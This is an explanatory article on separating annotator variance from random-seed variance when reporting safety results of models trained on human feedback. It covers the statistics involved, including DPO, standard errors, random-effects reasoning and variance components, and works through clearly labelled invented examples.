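# Annotator Variance and Random-Seed Variance in Models Trained on Human Feedback

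## What changes when a model is trained on human feedback twice

Training on human feedback is a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. People called annotators mark which of two responses they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. If a laboratory repeats the whole procedure, the second model will differ from the first. This can happen because different annotators marked the responses, or because the same preferences were used in a training run with a different seed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

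Suppose a paper reports a model's harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, as 5 ± 1 per cent. The figure comes from three training runs, with rates of 4, 5 and 6 per cent, that used the same labels but different random seeds. A second laboratory follows the recipe with its own annotators and gets 9 per cent. The error bar is not enough to tell whether the result failed to replicate, because it measures only the variation between seeds, and the second laboratory changed both the seeds and the annotators. That laboratory should be prepared for a rate further from 5 per cent than the error bar suggests, but it cannot work out from the paper how much further.

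Published safety work often reports this much or less. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals hold up under attack, used three seeds for its own method and one for each rival method. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a single figure, 97.24 per cent, for the share of harmless responses from its main model, which was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public set of about 27,000 labelled training items. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same set, and both papers cite earlier work that did too. If the papers that used this set agree, their results still come from many training runs on a single round of annotation.

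### From items to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers fine-tuned a model on those answers. Annotators then received prompts, usually from customers, and ranked between four and nine sampled model responses to each one. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one annotator's ranking for one prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

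Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together. To save money, they also had only one contractor label most comparisons. A dataset can therefore contain many comparisons and still record only one person's judgment for most of them.

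The reward model turns these choices into scores. It takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers usually link the numbers to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. It is 50 per cent when the two rewards are equal and about 73 per cent when the first response's reward is higher by 1. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

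The formula has no term for the annotator. Suppose that, for some kind of request, seven in ten annotators always prefer a blunt refusal and the other three always prefer a cautious answer. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each item, the data look the same as if every annotator chose the refusal 70 per cent of the time. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in both cases. If only four in ten annotators preferred the refusal, the gap would be about −0.41, and the reward model would rank the cautious answer higher. Retraining with new seeds cannot reveal this dependence on the annotator pool, because every run uses the same recorded choices.

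In the last stage the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, normally the one it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

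KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the best policy for this objective has a known form: the reference probability of each response, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and divided by a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

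$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the normalising term. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices in terms of the policy alone, and the developer can fit the policy to those choices directly by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

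Here *y_w* is the response the annotator chose, *y_l* is the one the annotator rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO on a fixed dataset removes some of the randomness because it doesn't train a reward model or sample from the policy during training. It still depends on the annotators' choices and assumes that one reward function describes all annotators.

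| Stage | Where people enter | Where random numbers enter |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Customers and annotators write prompts; researchers filter them | Choice of prompts; sampling of the responses |
| Comparisons | Annotators choose; researchers write the instructions and rule on hard cases | Which annotator gets which item; the order of responses on the screen |
| Reward model | Only through the recorded choices | Initial weights of the new output layer; order of the data |
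| Policy, by reinforcement learning | Only through the reward model | Order of prompts; sampling of the responses that the reward model scores |
| Policy, by DPO | Only through the recorded choices | Order of the data; initial weights of any added layers |
| Safety test | Whoever judges the responses | Sampling of the responses |

The last row still matters after training ends. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse flipped when only the sampling changed. The average flip rate was 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, where sampling is as close to deterministic as possible, and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. Some of the measured difference between two training runs may therefore come from sampling during the test.

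Annotator variance and seed variance cannot always be separated. In online DPO, the policy writes new responses throughout training, and a person or model labels them as they appear. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with another model as the labeller. A new seed changes the responses, so the labeller judges different items. The experimenter can therefore keep the same labeller across seeds, but not the same set of labels.

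### Variance, standard deviation and standard error

The three invented runs from earlier gave 4, 5 and 6 per cent, with a mean of 5. Their deviations from the mean are −1, 0 and 1. The variance is the sum of the squared deviations divided by one less than the number of runs, here 2/2 = 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is also 1. It is measured in the original units, here percentage points, and describes how far a single run typically falls from the mean.

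The standard error describes how far the mean is likely to be from its true value. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 1/√3, or 0.58 points.

Suppose the laboratory now trains six more models on the same labels and gets 3, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 per cent. The mean of all nine is still 5. The squared deviations add up to 8, so the variance is 8/8 = 1 and the standard deviation is 1 point, as before. The standard error has dropped to 1/√9, or 0.33. Extra runs make the estimate of the average more precise because high and low runs cancel, but they don't make any single run more predictable. With 100 runs of the same scatter, the standard error would be 0.1 points and the standard deviation would still be about 1. The 0.1 would not reassure the second laboratory, which has new annotators, because it measures only how precisely the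 first laboratory knows the average result of training on its own labels.

A "±" in a paper may stand for either quantity or for something else. Ouyang and colleagues use 95 per cent confidence intervals, while Oh and colleagues give standard deviations over three seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which studies ordinary fine-tuning without preference labels, uses bands that run from the lowest to the highest of five models. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

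*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares models trained on two versions of the safety labels, one of them from a judge, with five seeds for each version. On a set of hard prompts, the five seed-by-seed differences had a mean of −5.11 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.15, and multiplying that by 2.776, the value from Student's *t* distribution for five runs, gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.42. Three runs would give a much less precise estimate, because the multiplier would be 4.303. Changing the labels moved the result by about fifteen times the seed-to-seed standard deviation of the difference. This is one pair of label sets and one prompt set, so it gives no general ratio, but it shows that labels can have a large effect even when the seed interval is narrow.

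A standard deviation can also hide the fact that a few runs account for most of the spread. In one of Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, a small model's benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points. Two runs with no change and one that lost 28 points would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation, and Oh and colleagues attribute the spread to individual seeds that collapsed.

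### Who labelled the data

A second laboratory that repeats the training may change the individual annotators, the pool they came from, or the instructions they followed, while keeping the others the same.

Individual annotators matter because they disagree and contribute unequally. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so a different person would often have chosen a different label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

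The pool is the set of annotators and the method used to recruit them. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a commercial partner started with about 200 candidates, and the project kept the 70 who passed an assessment. *BeaverTails* (2023) also used 70 crowdworkers, but left recruitment entirely to a vendor and had no direct contact with them. OpenAI screened its contractors partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, which shifts a pool towards the researchers' views before labelling begins. If a laboratory hires new people through the same vendor and screening test, it changes the individuals but not the recruitment method. Recruiting in another country or dropping the screening changes the pool much more.

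The same annotators can give different labels when their instructions change. OpenAI asked its annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* followed their own opinions, while those for *Safe RLHF* used written guides meant to align their judgments with the research team's.

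In a study by Kim and colleagues, a reward model trained to score helpfulness rated SafeDPO well above the model it started from. Five human annotators, told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, favoured the starting model instead, calling 86.8 per cent of its responses helpful and 49.9 per cent of SafeDPO's. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two definitions of helpfulness. They are probably right, but the people changed along with the definition, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

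How much this variance should worry a developer depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide as representatives of a population. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, a disagreement between two of them means that at least one has made a mistake, and averaging out the disagreement is reasonable. If they represent a population, the disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn, and an unrepresentative pool gives the wrong answer however carefully each annotator works.

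### When the annotator is a model

Models now supply much of the feedback. Kim and colleagues define annotators as "human or model-based", and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes labels that a team of over 28 people produced jointly with an AI system. A model annotator is identified by its model and version, and its prompt takes the place of the instructions given to human annotators.

A model annotator can relabel the same items easily and cheaply. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, to score the same 3,888 records of AI agents at work, and built separate DPO datasets from each model's scores. The datasets included only pairs of responses whose scores differed by at least 2. The choice of annotator therefore determined both which pairs entered the training data and which response in each pair was preferred.

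Oh and colleagues also varied the model annotator. With DeBERTa, a small and weak judge, trained policies often won more than 90 per cent of comparisons against their starting point, while some lost over 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, one of the same policies won only 50 to 60 per cent. The win rates are not on a common scale because each judge scored the policies in its own setting, but the benchmark losses are comparable and were most severe under DeBERTa.

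## Choosing the claim that the error bar must support

An error bar describes how much a result varies when something changes, so its meaning depends on what the researchers changed. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, borrows terms for this from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the same operators repeat the same procedure under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when operators, instruments or locations change. A reproducibility estimate should come with a list of what changed and what did not.

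The paper checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) similarly requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. Its examples are the train/test split, initialization, the random drawing of some parameter, and the overall run. Annotators are not among them, so authors can follow the examples closely and still report only seed variation.

### Five claims

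A paper about a model trained on human feedback might be making any of five claims. The sample sentences below use invented figures for the harmful-response rate.

| The result recurs with | What must vary | What may stay fixed | A sentence the paper could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The same labels and a new seed | Seed | Labels, people, pool, instructions | "Over nine seeds on one set of labels, the rate averaged 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point." |
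| 2. Fresh labels from the same people | Seed; the round of labelling | People, pool, instructions | "The same 40 annotators labelled the items three times, a month apart, and the retrained models had rates between 4 and 7 per cent." |
| 3. New people from the same pool | Seed; the people | Vendor, screening test, instructions | "Across six groups hired through one vendor and one screening test, the rate had a standard deviation of 2 points." |
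| 4. A new pool or vendor | Seed; the people; how the laboratory recruits them | Instructions | "The rate was 5 per cent with vendor A's annotators and 9 per cent with vendor B's." |
| 5. New instructions | Seed; the wording or layout of the task | Pool | "The second version of the guidelines raised the rate by 3 points among annotators from one vendor." |

Every row keeps the items and the training recipe fixed. The fifth claim does not automatically include the fourth, so a laboratory that wants to cover new vendors and new instructions together has to vary both. Making only the first claim is fine, but it is a mistake to use the first row's error bar to support the third claim.

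People do not always repeat their own choices, so the second claim is less safe than it may look. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found steadier annotators, whose ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw a pair again after a delay. The two results are compatible, since a small shift can flip a close choice.

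Few projects check whether annotators agree with themselves over time. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported whether they did. The time between labels also matters, because annotators' criteria can gradually change, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls "labeler drift". To catch it, the researchers put comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and reference summaries into most batches and watched whether the preference rate changed.

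InstructGPT offers partial evidence for the third claim. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was around 70 per cent for both familiar and held-out annotators, with a difference of less than three percentage points. They conclude only that their reward models generalise to annotators "drawn from the same set", which is the third claim. They tested only the reward models, so the result doesn't show how much a policy would change with different annotators.

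To test the fourth claim, researchers have to change how they recruit. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) did this for a different task, naming the emotions in videos of faces. It used annotator pools in Budapest, Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City, all working on the same platform.

The fifth claim can fail even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of one task, marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Some annotators saw both questions on one screen, others saw them on separate screens, and others answered one question for all their tweets before starting the second. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 26.8 to 33.5 per cent across layouts. They then trained classifiers on each layout's labels, with ten seeds per layout. Average balanced accuracy on offensive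 language ranged from 77.2 to 80.2 per cent. Each layout had its own group of about 180 annotators, so a little of this spread may come from differences between the groups.

### Fixed and random annotators

Statisticians treat annotators as a fixed factor if the claim concerns only these particular people, and as a random factor if they stand for others whom the laboratory might have hired. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the words and pictures in psychology experiments can be a random factor as long as the researcher could have chosen others, even if they were not sampled at random. By that standard annotators are nearly always a random factor, because hardly any paper makes claims only about the particular people who labeled its data.

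Psychologists have called the opposite mistake the fixed-effect fallacy since 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. Two experimenters each pick a small set of nouns and verbs, test many participants, and find statistically significant differences in opposite directions. Both results are real for the words used, but neither experimenter has learned much about nouns and verbs in general, and recruiting more participants would not help.

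Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had the same problem with their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Three Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, the emojis that eight language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Each annotator rated every model on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The best and worst models were 0.34 points apart.

Whether that gap is large depends on the yardstick. One candidate is the residual, the scatter left over once the analysis has allowed for models, sentences, annotators and the combinations of any two of them. Its mean square, a measure of average variation, was 0.64. The other is the interaction between annotators and models, which captures how much the three people disagreed about which models were better. Its mean square was 20.25. Each model's average rests on 290 × 3 = 870 ratings, so the standard error of the difference between two models is

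$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{mean square}}{870}}$$

| | Annotators fixed | Annotators random |
|---|---|---|
| The claim concerns | These three people | People who might have taken their place |
| Mean square used | 0.64 (residual) | 20.25 (annotators × models) |
| Standard error of a difference | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Best minus worst, with 95 per cent interval | 0.34 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.46 |
| Significant differences among 28 pairs of models | 19 | 0 |

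Both columns are correct. These three people, taken together, preferred some models to others, but the data give no good reason to expect three other people to prefer the same ones. When Sadab and Sakhawat removed one annotator at a time, the winner changed in two cases out of three, and one model ranged from first place to last. Rating more sentences would shrink the width of the left-hand interval towards zero but barely change the right-hand one.

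The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but these differences in severity cancel when two models are compared, because a harsh annotator marks every model down. Something similar can happen when a laboratory compares two training methods on the same labels, so a comparison may need a different error bar from a single model's score.

An error bar can also seem to account for variance between annotators when it does not. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models by resampling safety ratings from DICES, a set of 350 conversations that were all rated by the same 123 people. One method drew annotators and included every rating each had given. The other drew ratings separately for each conversation and ignored who had given them, which treats a strict annotator's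 hundred ratings as a hundred independent opinions. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the *p*-value was 0.045 under the first method and 0.019 under the second.

The same choice arises when the annotators are models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three language models scoring students' written requests under four wordings of the instructions. The reliability coefficient, which is 1 when scores contain no error, was 0.93 if the claim covered any capable model and 0.98 if it covered only those three. Kishore accepts the higher figure for the narrower claim, provided researchers state which claim they are making.

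### Noise or judgement

Some researchers treat differences between annotators as measurement error that a good procedure averages away, while others think they are real differences of judgement that averaging hides.

There is evidence that some annotator disagreement is noise rather than a difference in values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found significant disagreement even among annotators who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. Many of the pairs came from a single model and were nearly equal in quality. Better evidence comes from people who contradict themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once in PRISM, a large international preference dataset. In 20 per cent of these pairs, the scores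 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to see how a difference in values could explain that.

Averaging removes annotators' errors only if those errors have no systematic direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that they may have one. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, since an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, anyone who treats the differences as noise has to check that the ratings are centred on the right answer.

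The case for treating annotator disagreement as judgement is that well-informed people reach different answers for reasons they would stand by. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing for mental-health AI, describes the disagreement among its experts as "framework-based and normative". If so, adding experts gives a more precise average of incompatible positions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that pooling such labels determines which interpretations the model can still learn from. For example, if three in ten annotators always object to blunt refusals, the majority label omits their objection, and a model trained on that label can't learn from it.

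Repeating the whole data collection cannot show whether annotators consistently differ from one another or each annotator's own answers vary. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, analysed a task in which 15 people per round chose the concepts relevant to a news video. Agreement within each round was low, between 0.25 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet the share of people choosing each concept was nearly the same from round to round, with correlations of 0.85 or more. Inel and colleagues infer that the disagreement is intrinsic to the task, and it probably is. But either kind of variation could produce these stable shares, and the pooled choices that train a reward model don't separate the two either.

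Asking the same people again separates settled minority views from guesses, because someone with a settled view will repeat it and someone who is guessing will often give a different answer. This makes the second claim in the table more useful than it looks. But a repeated answer does not prove a difference in values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. Clearer instructions are the remedy in that case. Harvey and colleagues likewise note that, in labelling generally, retraining annotators helps with careless errors but not with vague instructions or items that lack the information needed to judge them.

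An error bar for the third claim must include differences between annotators whether they are slips or convictions, because a laboratory that hires new people will encounter both. Hiring more people narrows the error bar in either case. The dispute does affect what else the team should report. If it regards the differences as noise, it should say how many labels it averaged per item and how often annotators repeated their own choices. If it regards them as judgement, the average may be a compromise that many of its annotators would reject, so it should keep the individual labels, show results for the main groups or viewpoints, and say whose judgement the model follows.

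### Differences that have a direction

Belz gives an example from the British Museum, where staff weighed an Iron Age neck ring seven times over 30 years. Two readings were 92 grams and the other five were between 87.2 and 88.1. Most of the difference comes from a cleaning in 1991, when conservators removed dirt and corrosion. A standard deviation over all seven readings would make the scales look unreliable. It is more useful to report that cleaning removed four or five grams and that later weighings agree to within a gram.

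Results from different annotator populations should also be reported separately. Suppose models trained on vendor A's labels have a harmful-response rate of 5 per cent, models trained on vendor B's have a rate of 9 per cent, and the gap persists across several groups of annotators from each vendor. The mean and standard deviation of the two rates, 7 ± 2.8 per cent, describe neither vendor and don't show which one's labels produced the safer models. A developer about to hire vendor B needs to know that its rate was 4 percentage points higher, with an interval for that difference. Adding more annotators from vendor A would only make the 5 per cent estimate more precise.

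A handful of populations also provides almost no information about the variance among populations in general. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in severity between three models was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Two vendors would give an even less precise estimate, although the difference between those two vendors can be measured well.

One analysis can handle both kinds of variation. *Who and What?* (2026), which studies ratings of hateful and offensive language, gives each annotator a random intercept and treats characteristics such as age as fixed effects, which estimate the size and direction of average differences. It also lets these characteristics interact with the text, and finds that the influence of hateful words on offensiveness ratings depends on the annotator's age group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*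 (2025) applies the same approach to training by deliberately varying the demographic make-up of the feedback from 1,095 participants. In both designs, the individuals in a group can be treated as a sample of similar people, while the difference between groups is still reported as a result.

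## Splitting the variance between annotators and seeds

To put an error bar on a claim about new annotators, a laboratory needs labels from several annotator pools. In a crossed design it trains a model on each pool's labels with each of the same seeds, and treats every result as a sum:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

The outcome *y_ij*, for example a harmful-response rate, belongs to pool *i* and seed *j*. The grand mean μ is the average over all pools and seeds. The pool effect *a_i* is the distance between that average and the typical model trained on pool *i*'s labels, and *s_j* is the same for seed *j*. The residual *e_ij* is whatever remains. If the effects are independent random draws, their variances add:

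$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{ij}) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

These three terms are the variance components. Whether σ²_a covers new people or also new vendors depends on how the pools differ.

The method comes from educational testing, where a mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out as generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and recent work on language models still cites Brennan's textbook, *Generalizability Theory* (2001). For example, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) used the method in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* to compare two human and seven model raters of Chinese essays. The variance between pupils is the signal in testing, but in a retraining study an error bar may have to cover every component of the variance.

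### Four pools and three seeds

The following harmful-response rates, in per cent, are invented.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Pool 2 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Pool 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Pool 4 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Mean | 11 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12 |

The pool means differ from the grand mean of 12 by −1, 2, −3 and 2 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 18. Each pool mean averages three runs, so the sum of squares for pools is 3 × 18 = 54. Dividing by the number of pools minus one gives a mean square of 54/3 = 18. The seed means differ from 12 by −1, 0.5 and 0.5 points. Each averages four runs, so their sum of squares is 4 × 1.5 = 6 and their mean square is 6/2 = 3.

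Each run's residual is its actual rate minus the rate that its pool and seed predict. Pool 2 is 2 points above average and seed 3 is 0.5 above, so the predicted rate for the run that combines them is 14.5 per cent. The actual rate was 13, which leaves a residual of −1.5. The twelve squared residuals add up to 6. Dividing that sum by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a mean square of 1.

The pool mean square is not yet the pool component, because residual variation would make the pool means differ a little even if all annotators were interchangeable. On average it equals the residual variance plus three times the pool variance, three being the number of runs per pool. Subtracting and dividing isolates the component:

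| Source | Mean square | What it estimates | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | 18 | σ²_e + 3σ²_a | (18 − 1)/3 = 5.67 | 79% |
| Seeds | 3 | σ²_e + 4σ²_s | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | 7% |
| Residual | 1 | σ²_e | 1 | 14% |

Christensen, Borgbjerg and colleagues (2020), in *On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, apply the same estimators to different doctors' measurements of the same tumours, with doctors in place of pools.

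The 7 per cent for seeds leaves out the residual, which also changes with each new seed. Retraining on fixed labels therefore produces a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, or 21 per cent of the total. This matches the runs within each pool, whose variances are 1, 1, 1 and 3, with an average of 1.5. In a nested design, where each pool has its own seeds, the pool component becomes (18 − 1.5)/3 = 5.5. The only loss is that the laboratory can't split the 1.5 into seed and residual variance, which many claims don't require.

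Now suppose a laboratory had hired only pool 1. Its three runs have a mean of 11 per cent and a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58. That is the right figure for a claim about these labels. For a claim about new pools, the variance of the same mean is

$$5.67 + \frac{0.5}{3} + \frac{1}{3} = 6.17$$

and the standard error is 2.48, more than four times as large. Seed effects and residuals partly cancel over three runs, but all three runs share one pool effect. Even a hundred seeds would bring the standard error down only to 2.38.

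A laboratory with all four pools can report the grand mean of 12 with a variance of 5.67/4 + 0.5/3 + 1/12 = 1.67, which gives a standard error of 1.29. If it treated the twelve runs as independent, it would get a standard error of 0.71.

### What the residual hides

Pool 2's run with seed 3 came out 1.5 points below its prediction. The data order set by seed 3 may suit pool 2's labels, which would be an interaction between pool and seed and would recur if the laboratory repeated the run. The gap could also be noise that would not recur. With only one run per cell of the table, the laboratory cannot separate the two, so the residual component is their sum.

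Repeated runs separate the interaction from the noise, because only the noise changes between runs of the same cell. Suppose the laboratory runs each cell twice and the rates in the table are averages of the two runs. The variance between the two runs in a cell then comes only from noise. If this variance averages 0.8 across cells, noise contributes 0.8/2 = 0.4 to the variance of a two-run average, and the interaction accounts for the other 0.6 of the residual.

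Repeating a run with the same labels and seed is useful only if something can vary between the runs. If the seed fixes every random choice and the hardware is deterministic, the second run reproduces the first model exactly. Otherwise, results can differ because of arithmetic on hardware that isn't fully deterministic or random draws that the experimenter leaves outside the seed. They can also differ because of the sampling of responses in the safety test. With 1,000 prompts and a rate of 12 per cent, this sampling can add a variance of up to 0.12 × 0.88/1,000, or 1.06 in squared percentage points, which would be enough to account for the entire residual in the table.

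In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how consistently language models grade other models' answers. Each judge was to grade every answer three times. At first, the service relaying the requests returned a stored copy of the first grading in 99.8 per cent of the repeated cells, so the noise appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the fault because each response carried an identifier. A retraining study should similarly check that its repeats are new runs and not reloaded checkpoints or cached answers.

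Testing one trained model several times takes less compute than retraining it, but captures fewer sources of noise. Verhelst's *Generalizability Theory* (2004), a guide written for the Council of Europe, describes a music contest in which each student could play a piece either once before the whole jury or separately for each juror. If the student plays only once, a slip lowers every juror's score, so the scores are not independent. Similarly, ten tests of one trained model share the chance effects of a single training run. Their spread measures test noise, and any noise from training stays mixed with the interaction.

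### Varying one source at a time

A simpler plan is to vary the seeds with one pool and then the pools with one seed, but the answer depends on which pool and which seed the experimenter holds fixed. In the table, the variance between seeds is 1 for pool 1 and 3 for pool 4. The variance between pools is 6.7 with seed 1, 9 with seed 2 and 4.3 with seed 3.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, found that this had misled earlier work on text classifiers. Much of that work concerned in-context learning, where a model is given a few labelled examples in its prompt but no further training. The choice of examples and their order are random. Some papers had concluded that the order consistently matters, while others found that the effect disappeared when they chose the examples more carefully.

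Pecher and colleagues varied one random choice over ten settings while holding the others fixed, and measured the standard deviation of the scores. They repeated this with 20 different settings of the other choices and averaged the standard deviations. The results below are for classifying the sentiment of sentences, in points of F1, a measure of accuracy.

| Model | Choice under study | Everything varied | Others fixed at one setting | Averaged over settings |
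|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | Order of the examples | 2.24 | 3.01 | 0.87 |
| Zephyr-7B | Order of the examples | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | Which examples | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

With the other choices fixed at one setting, the order of the examples alone seemed to change Flan-T5's results more than all the choices together did. For Zephyr-7B, order seemed more than twice as important as the selection of examples, but averaging over settings of the other choices reversed that ranking. Across all their datasets, Pecher and colleagues no longer found a consistent effect of order, even when they chose the examples at random.

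They also tried the common practice of changing the whole seed and attributing the spread to one factor. For Zephyr-7B, this gave every factor a standard deviation between 1.05 and 1.19, close to the total. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it hired new annotators, trained with new seeds and called the whole difference annotator variance.

Their averages no longer depend on one arbitrary setting, but they aren't variance components, because they average standard deviations rather than variances and still contain the interaction. The matching calculation for seeds in the four-pool table averages 1, 1, 1 and 1.73 to get 1.18, whereas the variance method gives √1.5, or 1.22. The study didn't include annotator identity as a factor, so its effect sizes don't carry over to annotators. Its design would also be hard to apply to a chat model, because it took 200 runs per factor for in-context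 learning and 1,000 for models with further training, far more than most laboratories could manage.

A smaller crossed design can already correct gross errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) provides a close parallel to annotator pools and training seeds. A language model wrote reward functions for simulated control tasks, and the researchers trained an agent on each function with different seeds. They first varied the functions with the seed fixed, and the seeds with the function fixed. For the two continuous-control tasks that they later re-examined, this gave seed shares of 276 and 440 per cent of the total variance, which are impossible because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. They then trained agents on all 25 combinations of five functions and five seeds, and the seed shares were 23 and 30 per cent.

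### How little four pools reveal about their variance

The pool component of 5.67 is estimated from only four pool means. If the effects and residuals are normally distributed, the sum of squares for pools divided by the expected mean square follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has 95 per cent of its probability between 0.216 and 9.35. The 95 per cent interval for the expected mean square therefore runs from 54/9.35 = 5.8 to 54/0.216 = 250. Subtracting the residual of 1 and dividing by 3 gives an interval of roughly 1.6 to 83 for the pool component, or a standard deviation between pools of 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points. The calculation treats the residual as known, which makes little difference because the residual is much smaller than the pool mean square.

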